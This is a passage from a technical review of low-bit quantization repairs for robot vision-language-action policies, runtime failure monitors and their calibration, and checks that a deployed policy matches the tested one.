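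### Calibrating on the policy's own runs

The LoopQ quantizer has two steps, both of which keep the storage format of QTIP, the strongest general 2-bit method in these tests. QTIP looks up weights in pairs from a table of 512 entries per layer.

The first step changes the sample inputs. Chen and colleagues quantize the policy using demonstrations, run the resulting 2-bit policy 256 times in ordinary simulated tasks and take one state from each run. They also make copies of the demonstration images with altered lighting or slight cropping. They then compute

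*H*<sub>new</sub> = *H*<sub>demo</sub> + Σ *w*<sub>s</sub>*H*<sub>s</sub>

over the three added sources (lighting, crops and the policy's own states), with weights *w*<sub>s</sub> that make the additions count as much in total as the demonstrations. Finally, they quantize the original network again using *H*<sub>new</sub>. This step involves no training, and nobody has to label the correct actions.

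For GR00T N1.7, the new calibration reduced the output error on the policy's own states in 427 of 432 layers. The typical reduction was 14% in the action head and 3% in the backbone. As in the two-weight example, the policy became slightly less accurate on demonstrations. In the action head, each 1% of added error on demonstrations came with a 4.6% reduction in error on the policy's own states.

The effect on success was smaller and depended on the mix of data. The table shows success on LIBERO-Plus for GR00T N1.7 with 2-bit weights, before the second step.

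| Calibration data | Both perturbations | Moved camera | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 55.9% | 54.4% | 57.4% |
| Plus the policy's own states | 54.8% | 56.4% | 53.2% |
| Plus altered images | 55.4% | 56.6% | 54.2% |
| Plus both | 57.5% | 57.8% | 57.2% |

Adding only the policy's own states lowered the average by 1.1 points, which suggests that drift was not the main cause of failure. Only the full combination helped, and halving or doubling the weight of the added data removed the gain. Chen and colleagues compared these settings on the same 1,000 tasks they used for their main results, so the best setting may look somewhat better than it would on new tasks.

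### Aligning what the action head reads

The second step repairs the connection between the backbone and the action head. The action head receives information about the scene through attention, as a weighted mixture of the backbone's tokens:

*o* = softmax(*qK*<sup>⊤</sup> / √*d*)*V*.

The action head supplies the queries *q*, and the backbone supplies the keys *K* and values *V*. The constant *d* is the length of each query. Chen and colleagues call the result *o* a readout.

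When full-precision and 2-bit versions of π0.5 processed the same images from one run, rounding shifted the readout by nearly the same amount in the same direction at all 19 policy calls. The error therefore didn't grow over the run when the images were identical, though it may cause the robot to start drifting.

To correct it, they train the quantized policy to match the full-precision policy's readouts and predicted movements, using 256 demonstration observations, 40 of which they hold back to choose the best version. Training leaves the 2-bit codes fixed and changes only the lookup tables, the scale of each row of weights and the normalization weights. For π0.5, it also leaves the action head unchanged. A penalty keeps the weights close to their original values. After both steps, the average distance between π0.5's readouts and the full-precision ones was about half as large as before.

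| Version | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 61.8% | 76.5% |
| QTIP, 2 bits | 55.9% | 72.6% |
| LoopQ quantizer, first step only | 57.5% | 73.4% |
| LoopQ quantizer, both steps | 60.4% | 74.9% |

The LoopQ quantizer recovers about three quarters of QTIP's loss on GR00T N1.7 and about three fifths on π0.5. On both policies, nearly two thirds of the recovery comes from the second step, which trains only on demonstrations. The first step, recalibration, gives the paper *Quantizing in the Loop* its name but contributes less of the improvement. The second step might still depend on the first, because all the fine-tuned versions in the published comparison started from the recalibrated policy.

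These results cover only moved cameras and new starting poses, not rewritten instructions or image noise, under which some other low-bit policies performed much worse in the LoopQ benchmark. The repair also has limits at lower precision. With 1-bit weights, π0.5 reached 80.0% on standard LIBERO, compared with 65.6% for QTIP, but only 49.8% on LIBERO-Plus. Adding the second step after the first raised GR00T N1.7's score on LIBERO-Plus from 8.1% to 29.2%.

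On the physical AgileX Piper arm, the 2-bit π0.5 succeeded in 58 of 75 attempts and the full-precision version in 59. Both versions succeeded in all 25 attempts at stacking a cup on a roll of tape and in 21 of 25 at putting a lemon in a lidded bin. In a cluttered scene with two objects to move, the 2-bit version succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts and the full-precision version in 13. With so few attempts, the difference in overall success rate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, but the result rules out a collapse.

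### Correcting the largest disagreements

Ruan and colleagues investigated which of a quantized policy's errors matter. They ran GR00T N1.5, quantized with QuantVLA, on LIBERO-Plus. At each state, they gave the quantized and full-precision policies the same image and starting noise and measured their disagreement as

*q*<sub>t</sub> = ‖*a*<sup>Q</sup> − *a*<sup>F</sup>‖² / *D*,

where *a*<sup>Q</sup> and *a*<sup>F</sup> are the two actions and *D* is the number of values in an action. At most states the policies nearly agreed, and at a small share they disagreed strongly. The researchers then repeated the runs, replacing the quantized action with the full-precision one at selected states.

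| States where the full-precision action took over | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 66.4% |
| Random states | 68.2% |
| States with small disagreement | 66.2% |
| States with large disagreement | 73.8% |
| All states (the full-precision policy) | 81.6% |

Replacing the actions that differed most recovered about half of the loss. Most of the gain came with image noise, where success rose from 61.2% to 87.5%, and with rewritten instructions, where it rose from 60.0% to 76.2%. Success did not improve with new starting poses.

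Ruan and colleagues also conclude that full-precision guidance can do harm where the policies already agree. Their evidence is a drop of 0.2 points, or about one attempt out of a likely 560. So small a drop is consistent with guidance having almost no effect there, as it should when it swaps an action for a nearly identical one.

Their repair, PIVOT-Q, trains the quantized policy on states from its own runs, with the full-precision policy as the teacher. This closely resembles the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed for compounding error, except that a network takes the place of the human expert. PIVOT-Q proceeds as follows:

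1. The quantized policy controls the robot in simulation, and the program records its disagreement with the teacher at every state.
2. The program divides each run into four phases and ranks the states in each phase by their current disagreement and by the average disagreement over the next four steps, with nearer steps counting more.
3. It selects the top 20% of states by the mean of the two ranks, keeping the selected states at least four steps apart.
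4. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter so that the quantized policy's actions at those states move toward the teacher's. An extra loss term, the Behavioral Anchor, discourages changes in ordinary, undisturbed scenes.

The table shows average success on LIBERO-Plus over three runs of 560 attempts. The fourth column shows ordinary distillation, which trains on every recorded state.

| Policy and quantizer | Full precision | Quantized | Trained on all states | PIVOT-Q |
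|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA | 75.7% | 66.4% | 74.1% | 75.7% |
| π0.5, QuantVLA | 94.6% | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| GR00T N1.5, HoloQ-VLA | 75.7% | 73.9% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| π0.5, HoloQ-VLA | 94.5% | 91.6% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, QVLA | 74.2% | 63.6% | 69.0% | 69.2% |

PIVOT-Q improved all five quantized policies by 2.1 to 9.2 points, but careful selection of states contributed little. On GR00T N1.5 with QuantVLA, PIVOT-Q reached 75.7%, compared with 74.8% for choosing 20% of the states at random and 75.1% for spacing them evenly. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

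The advantage over training on all states is also doubtful, because the version trained on all states had no Behavioral Anchor. Without the anchor, PIVOT-Q scored 74.4% on GR00T N1.5, almost the same as that version's 74.1%. The selection doesn't save many calls to the teacher either, since finding the largest disagreements requires the teacher's action at every state. Random selection would avoid most of those calls.

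The intervention results are compatible with the training results. Replacing an action helps only at that moment, so when it is replaced matters a great deal. Training on one state also changes how the policy acts in similar states, so training on a random sample of states may be enough.

### PIVOT-Q practiced on its test tasks

Ruan and colleagues trained and tested the PIVOT-Q policies on the same task configurations, perturbations and saved starting states. Only the random seeds, which affect chance events during a run, differed. They write in their appendix that the results do not measure "transfer to held-out tasks or perturbation configurations". A robot in use would encounter a camera angle or a tablecloth that it had not trained with.

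The main training runs used perturbed scenes, so the results on standard LIBERO give some idea of how well the repair transfers to the standard tasks. Two of the five quantized policies had lost more than a point on those tasks.

| Policy and quantizer | Loss on LIBERO-Plus | Recovered | Loss on standard LIBERO | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, QVLA | 10.6 points | 5.7 | 12.2 points | 1.6 |
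| π0.5, QuantVLA | 4.3 points | 2.9 | 1.9 points | 0.0 |

Both policies recovered more than half of their lost performance on the tasks they had practiced, but little or none on the standard tasks, even though the Behavioral Anchor used undisturbed scenes. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest the repair is fairly specific to its training scenes.

Research on driving supports the same conclusion. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) kept the teacher, loss and training budget fixed and varied only the driving situations used for training. Distillation recovered either part or all of the lost driving behavior, depending on those situations. A fair test of PIVOT-Q would train on some perturbations and measure success on others.

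### Estimating drift without running the policy

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DA-PTQ*, try to account for drift using only 512 recorded demonstrations. They describe the accumulated error in the gripper's position after *T* steps as

*E*<sub>T</sub> = Σ *J*<sub>t</sub>*ε*<sub>t</sub>,

where *ε*<sub>t</sub> is the error in the action at step *t* and the matrix *J*<sub>t</sub> (the Jacobian) converts it into an error in position. In this formula, errors simply add up. It leaves out the feedback central to Chen and colleagues' account, in which a wrong position produces a new image and the new image leads to a worse action.

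DA-PTQ simplifies further. An action in these tests consists of three shifts, three rotations and a gripper command, and the method treats these seven numbers as the joints of an imaginary flat arm, in which an error in an early joint moves everything after it. It gives more weight to the numbers whose errors matter most in this arm, then keeps the action-head layers that affect those numbers most at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4. But the order of the seven numbers is only a convention, and a sideways shift of a real gripper doesn't act on the later numbers in this way, so it's unclear whether the weights measure drift at all.

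The other half of DA-PTQ is easier to justify. Like the second step of the LoopQ quantizer, it corrects what the action head receives from the backbone. It restores each channel's full-precision mean and spread, and uses a small matrix to correct the relationships between channels. The corrections become part of the stored weights, so they take no extra time when the robot runs.

Xu, Wang and colleagues tested DA-PTQ at W4A8 on CogACT, a VLA with a diffusion action head, in the SIMPLER simulator.

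| Simulated robot and conditions | Full precision | QuantVLA | DA-PTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX | 51.3% | 43.5% | 48.9% |
| Google robot, standard scenes | 74.8% | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| Google robot, varied scenes | 61.3% | 49.4% | 51.7% |

DA-PTQ beat QuantVLA in all three tests, but it still lost 6 to 10 points on the Google robot, whose data was not used in calibration. The WidowX percentages are consistent with 23 attempts on each of four tasks. If so, DA-PTQ led there by 45 successes to 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

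On WidowX, the interface correction alone gave 43.8% and the choice of 16-bit layers alone gave 39.6%, so the method needs both parts to reach 48.9%. But this comparison doesn't show that the model of drift led to the right choice of layers. Keeping any group of layers at 16 bits might help, and the comparison doesn't include a version with the same number of 16-bit layers chosen another way.

Zheng and colleagues' DyQ-VLA instead makes corrections while the robot works. It keeps weights at 4 bits and sets activations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits before each policy call, using more bits when the last movement fell short of its plan in a way that suggests the policy is sensitive to errors. It also maintains a running estimate of the rotation error caused by rounding and subtracts it from the next commands. They report 18% to 20% fewer steps per task and 17% to 41% less rotation error. The drop in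 rotation error is surprising because, by their own analysis, rounding had barely changed that error, so the correction should have had little to remove.

### The cost of a repair

Each method needs something that ordinary rounding does not.

| Repair | Runs of the quantized policy | Use of the full-precision policy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoopQ quantizer, first step | 256 | Its weights only | None |
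| LoopQ quantizer, second step | None | Teacher on 256 observations | Tables, scales and normalization |
| PIVOT-Q | 560 across four suites | Teacher at every state | LoRA adapter |
| DA-PTQ | None | Source of reference statistics | None |

The computation required is modest. On a single workstation GPU, Chen and colleagues needed 32 minutes to collect the runs for GR00T N1.7 and 18.7 hours for the second step. For π0.5, the second step took 3.3 hours. A developer does this once, and the robot's computer never has to hold the full-precision policy.

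Collecting the runs may be harder than processing them. In simulation, a policy can fail hundreds of times without breaking anything. For the physical arm, Chen and colleagues had to collect the states by letting the unrepaired 2-bit policy control the arm. A developer without a good simulator of the workplace would have to do the same, and low-bit policies sometimes move a robot jerkily enough to damage it.

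A student policy trained to match the full-precision policy also learns its weaknesses. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, full-precision GR00T N1.5 succeeded in only 41% of attempts from a new starting pose, so a student that copied it perfectly would have the same low success rate.

At 4 bits, the damage may be avoidable. In the LoopQ benchmark, rounding the weights of GR00T N1.5 to 4 bits with plain rounding caused none of the loss that QuantVLA caused. This method leaves activations at 16 bits, so it would not suit a developer who needs 8-bit arithmetic for speed, but one who mainly needs to save memory could try it before attempting a repair. At 2 bits there is no such easy alternative, since even QTIP performs worse under changed conditions.

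## Can a monitor detect that a policy is about to fail?

A monitor can partly detect that a policy is about to fail. The best monitors tested on VLAs catch most failures and stay silent on most successful runs, but they often raise the alarm a third to two-thirds of the way through a run, when the robot may already have made its mistake. Their false-alarm rates can also rise sharply when conditions change. No published test appears to cover a monitor on a quantized policy.

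A runtime monitor computes a risk score as the policy runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. Researchers often grade monitors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Another measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% and an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

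### Inconsistent plans and lack of progress

A policy that is working normally should mostly stick to its plans. Suppose it plans 16 actions, executes eight and plans again. The last eight actions of the old chunk and the first eight of the new one then cover the same moments. Sentinel, a monitor described by Agia, has the policy generate many chunks at each call and measures how much the two sets of overlapping actions differ. The risk score is the running total

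*η* = Σ *D*(old actions, new actions),

where *D* is a statistical distance between the two sets. Comparing sets rather than single chunks matters because a policy may reasonably pass an obstacle on either side, so two single chunks can differ by chance.

A robot can also fail while its actions stay consistent, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also asks GPT-4o, a vision-language model, whether the robot is failing, and gives it the task description, the camera images so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. When GPT-4o received only one image, it flagged every successful run as a failure.

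Sentinel combines a check on the consistency of the policy's actions with a vision-language model that checks task progress. Its alarm threshold can be set without failed runs; Agia et al. used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for a physical one. When a simulated robot had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the consistency check caught 99% of failures, after 15 seconds on average, and wrongly flagged 7% of successful runs. GPT-4o, used as the vision-language model, caught 69% of the failures, after 21 seconds. In tests where most failures involved a lack of progress, the consistency check caught only 44%, but the two parts together caught 93%. On a physical robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. Agia et al. note that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not predict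 them.

These tests used diffusion policies rather than VLAs, and the consistency check has had mixed results on VLAs. *SAFE* (2025) reports that, on long LIBERO tasks the monitors had not been trained on, the check had an ROC-AUC of 0.85 with π0-FAST but 0.48 with π0. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.48 with π0.5. A plausible reason for the low scores is that VLAs often carry out a familiar movement in the wrong scene, and their plans for that movement may still be consistent.

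### A classifier on the policy's activations

The SAFE monitor reads the policy's own activations. The SAFE paper plots the activations of π0-FAST during LIBERO runs and finds that activations from failing runs end up in the same region, even when the tasks differ. In one example, the activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

At each policy call, SAFE takes the final layer's activations *e*, just before the network turns them into an action, and passes them to a small network *g* with one or two layers. One version adds up the results,

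*s*<sub>t</sub> = Σ *σ*(*g*(*e*<sub>i</sub>)),

where *σ* squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1. Another version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one call to the next. Both train on successful and failed runs. They need to know only whether each run failed, and not when.

On tasks that the monitor had not trained on, the two versions of SAFE averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.78 and 0.77 over four combinations of policy and benchmark, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. But the policies tested on LIBERO had trained on that benchmark, so those tasks were new only to the monitor. With π0 on LIBERO, measuring how much ten sampled actions varied did slightly better than SAFE (0.75 vs. 0.73).

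A robot may work normally until the last few seconds of a failed run, so labeling the whole run as failed can mislabel normal behavior. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a monitor to score the riskiest moment of a failed run higher than the riskiest moment of a successful one. In failed runs, an extra loss term pushes scores up after their sharpest rise and down before it. They report up to 11.7% higher balanced accuracy than the best earlier classifier, with alarms close to when human annotators saw the failure begin.

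### Estimating progress from activations

Bhardwaj and colleagues use π0.5's activations to estimate how much of the task remains. They give each moment *t* of a successful demonstration of length *T* the label 1 − *t*/*T*, then fit a linear formula that predicts this label from the activations. The risk score is the difference between the estimate and what a typical run would have left:

*s*<sub>t</sub> = estimate − (1 − *t*/*μ*),

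where *μ* is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. An estimate of 0.8 at that point gives a score of 0.3, which means that the robot is behind.

These "progress probes" need only successful demonstrations for training, about 50 per task in the simulated tests. Over 600 simulated runs on six tasks, they reached an ROC-AUC of 0.91. The version of SAFE that adds up its outputs reached 0.93, but it also trained on failed runs. The next table shows the share of failures each monitor had detected at different points in the run, with the alarm level set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Robometer is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from video. The version in the table was fine-tuned on successful and failed runs of the test policy.

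| Monitor | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, running total | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

No monitor caught more than 37% of failures by halfway through a run. Some of the robots may not have made their mistake by then, so the monitors weren't necessarily late.

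The ROC-AUC over whole runs may also overstate how well the progress probe detects failure. Failed runs usually continue until time runs out, and the formula raises the score of any long run. At step 300 in the example, the score is at least 0.5 even if the probe estimates that the task is finished. An alarm based only on elapsed time would give much the same warnings, but the comparison doesn't include one.

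On a physical Franka arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their probe distinguishes failed moments from normal ones with an average ROC-AUC of 0.78, the best of the monitors they tested. But the six task scores they list for the probe average only 0.72, while those for another monitor, FAIL-Detect, average 0.76. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26, well below chance. With only 20 runs per task, the ranking is uncertain.

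### Disagreement between two copies of a policy

Networks trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, use this for policies that generate actions by flow matching. They fine-tune two copies of a policy on the same data in different random orders. Each time one copy refines its action chunk, the monitor asks both copies which way to change the unfinished chunk and averages the weighted difference between their answers:

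*s*/(1 − *s*) · ‖*v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>‖².

Here *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the two copies' outputs, and *s* rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished chunk. The weight makes late disagreements count more. It comes from a proof that, with exact flows, this sum measures how far apart the copies' action distributions are. The full score repeats the calculation with the copies' roles swapped and averages over several noise samples.

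The method needs no failed runs. Römer and colleagues set the alarm levels with 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on a physical Franka arm. Balanced accuracy was 79% on LIBERO-Plus and 73% on the arm, with unfamiliar objects added to the background. It averaged 72% over three benchmarks, compared with 64% for the best alternative. A second measure, which gives less credit for late alarms, averaged 60%. If they define this measure in the usual way, the alarm came a little under 40% of the way through the failed runs that the monitor caught.

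Disagreement between two copies of a policy can't reveal a mistake that both make. If every demonstration has the bowl in the same place, both copies may confidently reach for that place after someone moves the bowl.

### Predicting the result of an action

The monitors described so far evaluate what the robot currently sees or plans. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also tries to predict the situation that a proposed action chunk will produce.

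ReAP first trains a detector that estimates risk from the camera images alone. The training target is 0 throughout a successful run and climbs steadily from 0 to 1 in a failed one. ReAP then freezes the detector and trains a predictor. The predictor receives the proposed actions and the detector's compact summary of the current image, and it predicts what the summary will be after the robot has carried out those actions. The detector's last layer turns this predicted summary into a future risk. Either the current or the future risk can trigger the alarm.

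The table compares ReAP with the running-total version of SAFE in simulation. Fast-WAM is a policy built on a video model, and RoboTwin is a benchmark for two-armed robots. "Alarm" is how far through a failed run the alarm came, on average, with missed failures counted as 100%.

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE accuracy | SAFE alarm | ReAP accuracy | ReAP alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 68.7% | 64.1% | 77.0% | 32.6% |
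| π0, LIBERO | 86.9% | 37.8% | 86.5% | 39.5% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 66.8% | 60.5% | 78.5% | 30.6% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 55.9% | 71.9% | 77.9% | 59.2% |

ReAP was much better in three cases and about equal in the fourth. In physical tests with π0.5, its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth (69% for SAFE), 90% for stacking plates (89% for SAFE) and 80% for picking up cubes (68% for SAFE).

The predictor uses the proposed actions. When Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67%. But the image detector alone reached 74%, compared with 77% for the full monitor, so most of ReAP's advantage over SAFE in that test seems to come from the image detector, with a smaller gain from prediction.

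### Where to set the alarm

Most of these monitors use conformal prediction to set the alarm level. Suppose a developer has 19 successful runs and will accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The developer notes the highest risk score in each run, sorts the 19 numbers and sets the alarm to go off above the 18th smallest.

If a new successful run resembles the 19 old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It passes the alarm level only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. For *n* runs and a false-alarm target *α*, the alarm level is the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, counting from the lowest. This method limits false alarms for any risk score, however crude.

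The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the developer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate may be higher, with about an 8% chance that it exceeds 20%. With more calibration runs, the rate varies less from set to set.

Risk scores often rise during a normal run, so SAFE uses an alarm level that changes with time. At each moment, the level is the average score of successful runs plus a margin, which is set so that a chosen share of successful runs stays below the level from start to finish. Combining monitors weakens the guarantee on false alarms. ReAP sets separate levels for its detector and its predictor, so a 10% target for each guarantees only that their combined false-alarm rate is at most 20%.

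Conformal prediction can limit a monitor's false-alarm rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches failures. A monitor that always outputs zero risk never raises a false alarm, so it meets any false-alarm target. Agia points out that a guarantee about detection would also require failed runs to calibrate the monitor.

A monitor with a 10% false-alarm target is meant to flag at most 10% of successful runs, but far more than 10% of its alarms can be false. If a policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 runs, a monitor that flags 10% of the successes and catches 80% of the failures will raise 95 false alarms and 40 correct ones, so only about 30% of its alarms will be right. At the same two rates, that share falls as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to catch.

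### How changed conditions break the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if new successful runs resemble those used to calibrate the monitor. In Agia's box-closing test, three simple monitors measured how much the camera images differed from those in the calibration runs. With familiar boxes, they flagged 2% to 5% of successful runs, close to the 5% target. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, they flagged every successful run. Sentinel's consistency check flagged 6% of successful runs with familiar boxes and only 7% with unfamiliar ones, because a policy that can handle an unfamiliar box still plans consistently.

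The activations SAFE uses can also shift when the scene changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) therefore add perturbed runs to SAFE's training and calibration. In simulation, they put irrelevant objects in the scene or paraphrased the instruction, ran the policy again and recorded whether it succeeded. They then tested the monitor on 2,406 LIBERO-Plus runs for each policy. On a physical Franka arm, the added runs included clutter, reworded instructions and a few new objects. The test runs had stronger changes, such as new tasks, lighting and starting positions.

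The table gives F1 scores at a 10% false-alarm target. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of alarms that are correct and *R* is the share of failures caught. The last two columns give the reported ROC-AUC.

| Test | F1, always predicting failure | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | ROC-AUC, SAFE | ROC-AUC, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
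| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, Franka arm | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST improved every score, although its ROC-AUC gain with OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Rajaprakash and colleagues measured ROC-AUC only under the part of the curve between false-alarm targets of 10% and 90%. An ordinary ROC curve covers every alarm level, from never triggering to always triggering. The usual chance level of 0.5 therefore doesn't apply, and the several values below it aren't necessarily worse than guessing. A monitor that raised alarms at random, at exactly the target rates, would get (0.9² − 0.1²)/2 = 0.40. A monitor that always predicts failure gets 0, because its curve is a single point.

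A distribution shift changes the actual false-alarm rates and therefore which part of the curve the sweep covers, so even 0.40 isn't a fixed standard. With π0 in simulation, SAFE's area was only 0.33, but its F1 was 0.81, far above the 0.53 for always predicting failure. The areas are also an imperfect way to compare SAFE with SAFECAST, since some of the improvement might come from covering a wider part of the curve.

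The F1 scores on the arm are concerning. For π0, no tested alarm level achieved a higher F1 score than always predicting failure. That strategy scores well because roughly 58% of the test runs failed, but it would be useless as a monitor because it would stop every run. At the 10% target, F1 scores of 0.17 and 0.30 imply that SAFE caught only about a tenth of the failures and SAFECAST about a fifth. Scarce data may be part of the reason, since there were only 14 ordinary successful runs of π0 on the arm for calibrating the monitors.

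Simulation can supply some of the missing data. A monitor trained on simulated runs and calibrated on perturbed physical ones averaged an F1 of 0.52 over all alarm levels, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on physical runs alone. But pooling more varied runs, with new lighting, table textures and sentence structures, generally gave lower F1 scores than using only extra objects and paraphrases. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

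### What a monitor costs to run

The monitors differ far more in computing time than in accuracy. The times below come from different GPUs, all faster than a typical robot's computer, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| Monitor | Needs failed runs | Extra time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, consistency check | No | 157 ms |
| Sentinel, GPT-4o | No | 14 s |
| SAFE | Yes | 0.1–0.2 ms |
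| Progress probe | No | 0.03 ms |
| Two copies of the policy | No | 32–89 ms |
| ReAP, predictor | Yes | 14 ms |
| Robometer | No, but they help | 550 ms |

Monitors that read activations add almost no overhead because the policy already computes them. But an inference engine that fuses several operations may never write the needed activations to memory, and the developer would then have to modify the engine to export them.

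The consistency check is slow because it needs many action chunks per call. Liu and colleagues found that it raised the time for a call to π0.5 from 67 to 224 ms. Römer and colleagues cut the extra time for the two-copy monitor from 89 to 32 ms by comparing the copies at a single step with one noise sample. This lowered balanced accuracy on the arm only from 73% to 70%. Using four copies raised balanced accuracy to 78% but added 251 ms.

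In Agia's original tests, GPT-4o ran as a remote service and took 14 seconds to answer, which is 700 control steps at 50 targets a second. Such a check suits a robot that has stalled better than one that is about to knock over a glass. Newer models may answer faster, but a remote check still needs a network connection.

Memory also limits which monitors a robot can run. A second 16-bit copy of π0.5 would take up more memory than quantizing the backbone to 4 bits saves, and Robometer has more parameters than π0.5. On a robot with little memory, a small classifier or a progress probe is more realistic.

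### Does the monitor still work after quantization?

A developer might well train and calibrate a monitor on the full-precision policy and then quantize the policy to fit the robot's computer. There are no published tests of how this would affect the monitor, so we can only infer the effect from how the monitor works and how rounding changes the policy.

A progress probe is the easiest case to analyze. It multiplies the activations *z* by fixed weights *w*, so if rounding changes the activations by Δ*z*, the estimate changes by *w* · Δ*z*. If this change is +0.1 at every call, the robot seems a tenth of the task further behind than it is, and false alarms become more common. If it is −0.1, the alarm sounds late or not at all. The developer could correct a constant error by setting a new alarm level, but an error that varied with the scene would require a new probe.

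This kind of error is likely at 2 bits, because Chen and colleagues, who developed the LoopQ quantizer, found a nearly constant shift in what π0.5's action head receives from the backbone. The effect is probably small with 8-bit or ordinary 4-bit weights, since generic 4-bit methods barely changed GR00T's actions in tests by Bukhari and colleagues. The activations may have changed more, however.

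Quantization can also change how a policy fails. Xu and colleagues, who developed QVLA, noticed that after missing a distant object, the full-precision policy usually made a reasonable fallback movement, while some quantized policies moved jerkily back and forth without clearly trying again. Sentinel's consistency check might detect this jerky failure more easily. But if the quantized policy is also jerky in successful runs, false alarms would increase.

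Other failures at low precision involve smooth motion. In the physical test from *Quantize by Doing*, where a quantized π0.5 failed all six attempts, Xu and colleagues found that its gripper output never reached the 0.5 needed to trigger closing. A consistency check would probably miss this, but a monitor of task progress should eventually detect the lack of progress. SAFE might miss it if the full-precision policy never failed that way in the training runs.

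Quantizing only one copy in the two-copy monitor would make rounding error look like uncertainty. ReAP's image detector is probably the safest of these monitors because it reads only the camera images, which quantization can affect only through the robot's behavior.

An experiment could settle the matter by comparing four setups:

1. the full-precision policy with its own monitor;
2. the quantized policy with the same monitor and alarm level;
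3. the quantized policy with the same monitor, but an alarm level set from its own successful runs;
4. the quantized policy with a monitor trained and calibrated on its own runs.

All four setups should be tested on the same tasks and starting states, with and without perturbations, as Bukhari and colleagues did when comparing success rates. The comparison would cover false alarms, failures caught and warning times. If the second setup matched the first, the monitor could be reused unchanged. If only the third and fourth matched it, a new alarm threshold would be enough, and if only the fourth did, the monitor would need retraining. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 successful runs per setup, which is easy in simulation but slow on a physical robot arm.

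The researchers should also compare both versions' risk scores on the same recorded images, to rule out differences in how the robot moved.

Until someone runs this experiment, it is safer to calibrate the monitor on the quantized policy, running on the same inference engine the robot uses. Setting a new alarm level takes only a few dozen successful runs, but training a new classifier such as SAFE would also require failed runs.

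## How can one check that the deployed policy is the one that was tested?

The check must cover both the network file and the software around it. That software prepares the network's inputs and converts its outputs into commands, and one wrong setting there can make a reliable policy fail almost every time. Comparing the tested and deployed versions on recorded camera frames can expose such faults with little effort, but measuring how much harm they do requires full task runs.

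### The settings around the network

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, defines an "executable policy" with five parts: the network, the processing of images and instructions, the format of the network's actions, the scaling that turns those actions into physical ones, and the controller's conventions, such as the control rate and which gripper value means "close". Two deployments run the same policy only if they would send the same commands, or choose among them with the same probabilities, in every situation.

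The scaling is easy to get wrong because developers store it outside the network. During training, they convert each dimension of the recorded actions to a common range. At run time, the software reverses the conversion:

*a*<sub>i</sub> = *q*<sub>01,i</sub> + *z*<sub>i</sub>(*q*<sub>99,i</sub> − *q*<sub>01,i</sub>).

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the network's output for dimension *i*, and *q*<sub>01,i</sub> and *q*<sub>99,i</sub> are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that dimension in the training data. An output of 0 becomes *q*<sub>01,i</sub>, and an output of 1 becomes *q*<sub>99,i</sub>. The gripper command often skips this step.

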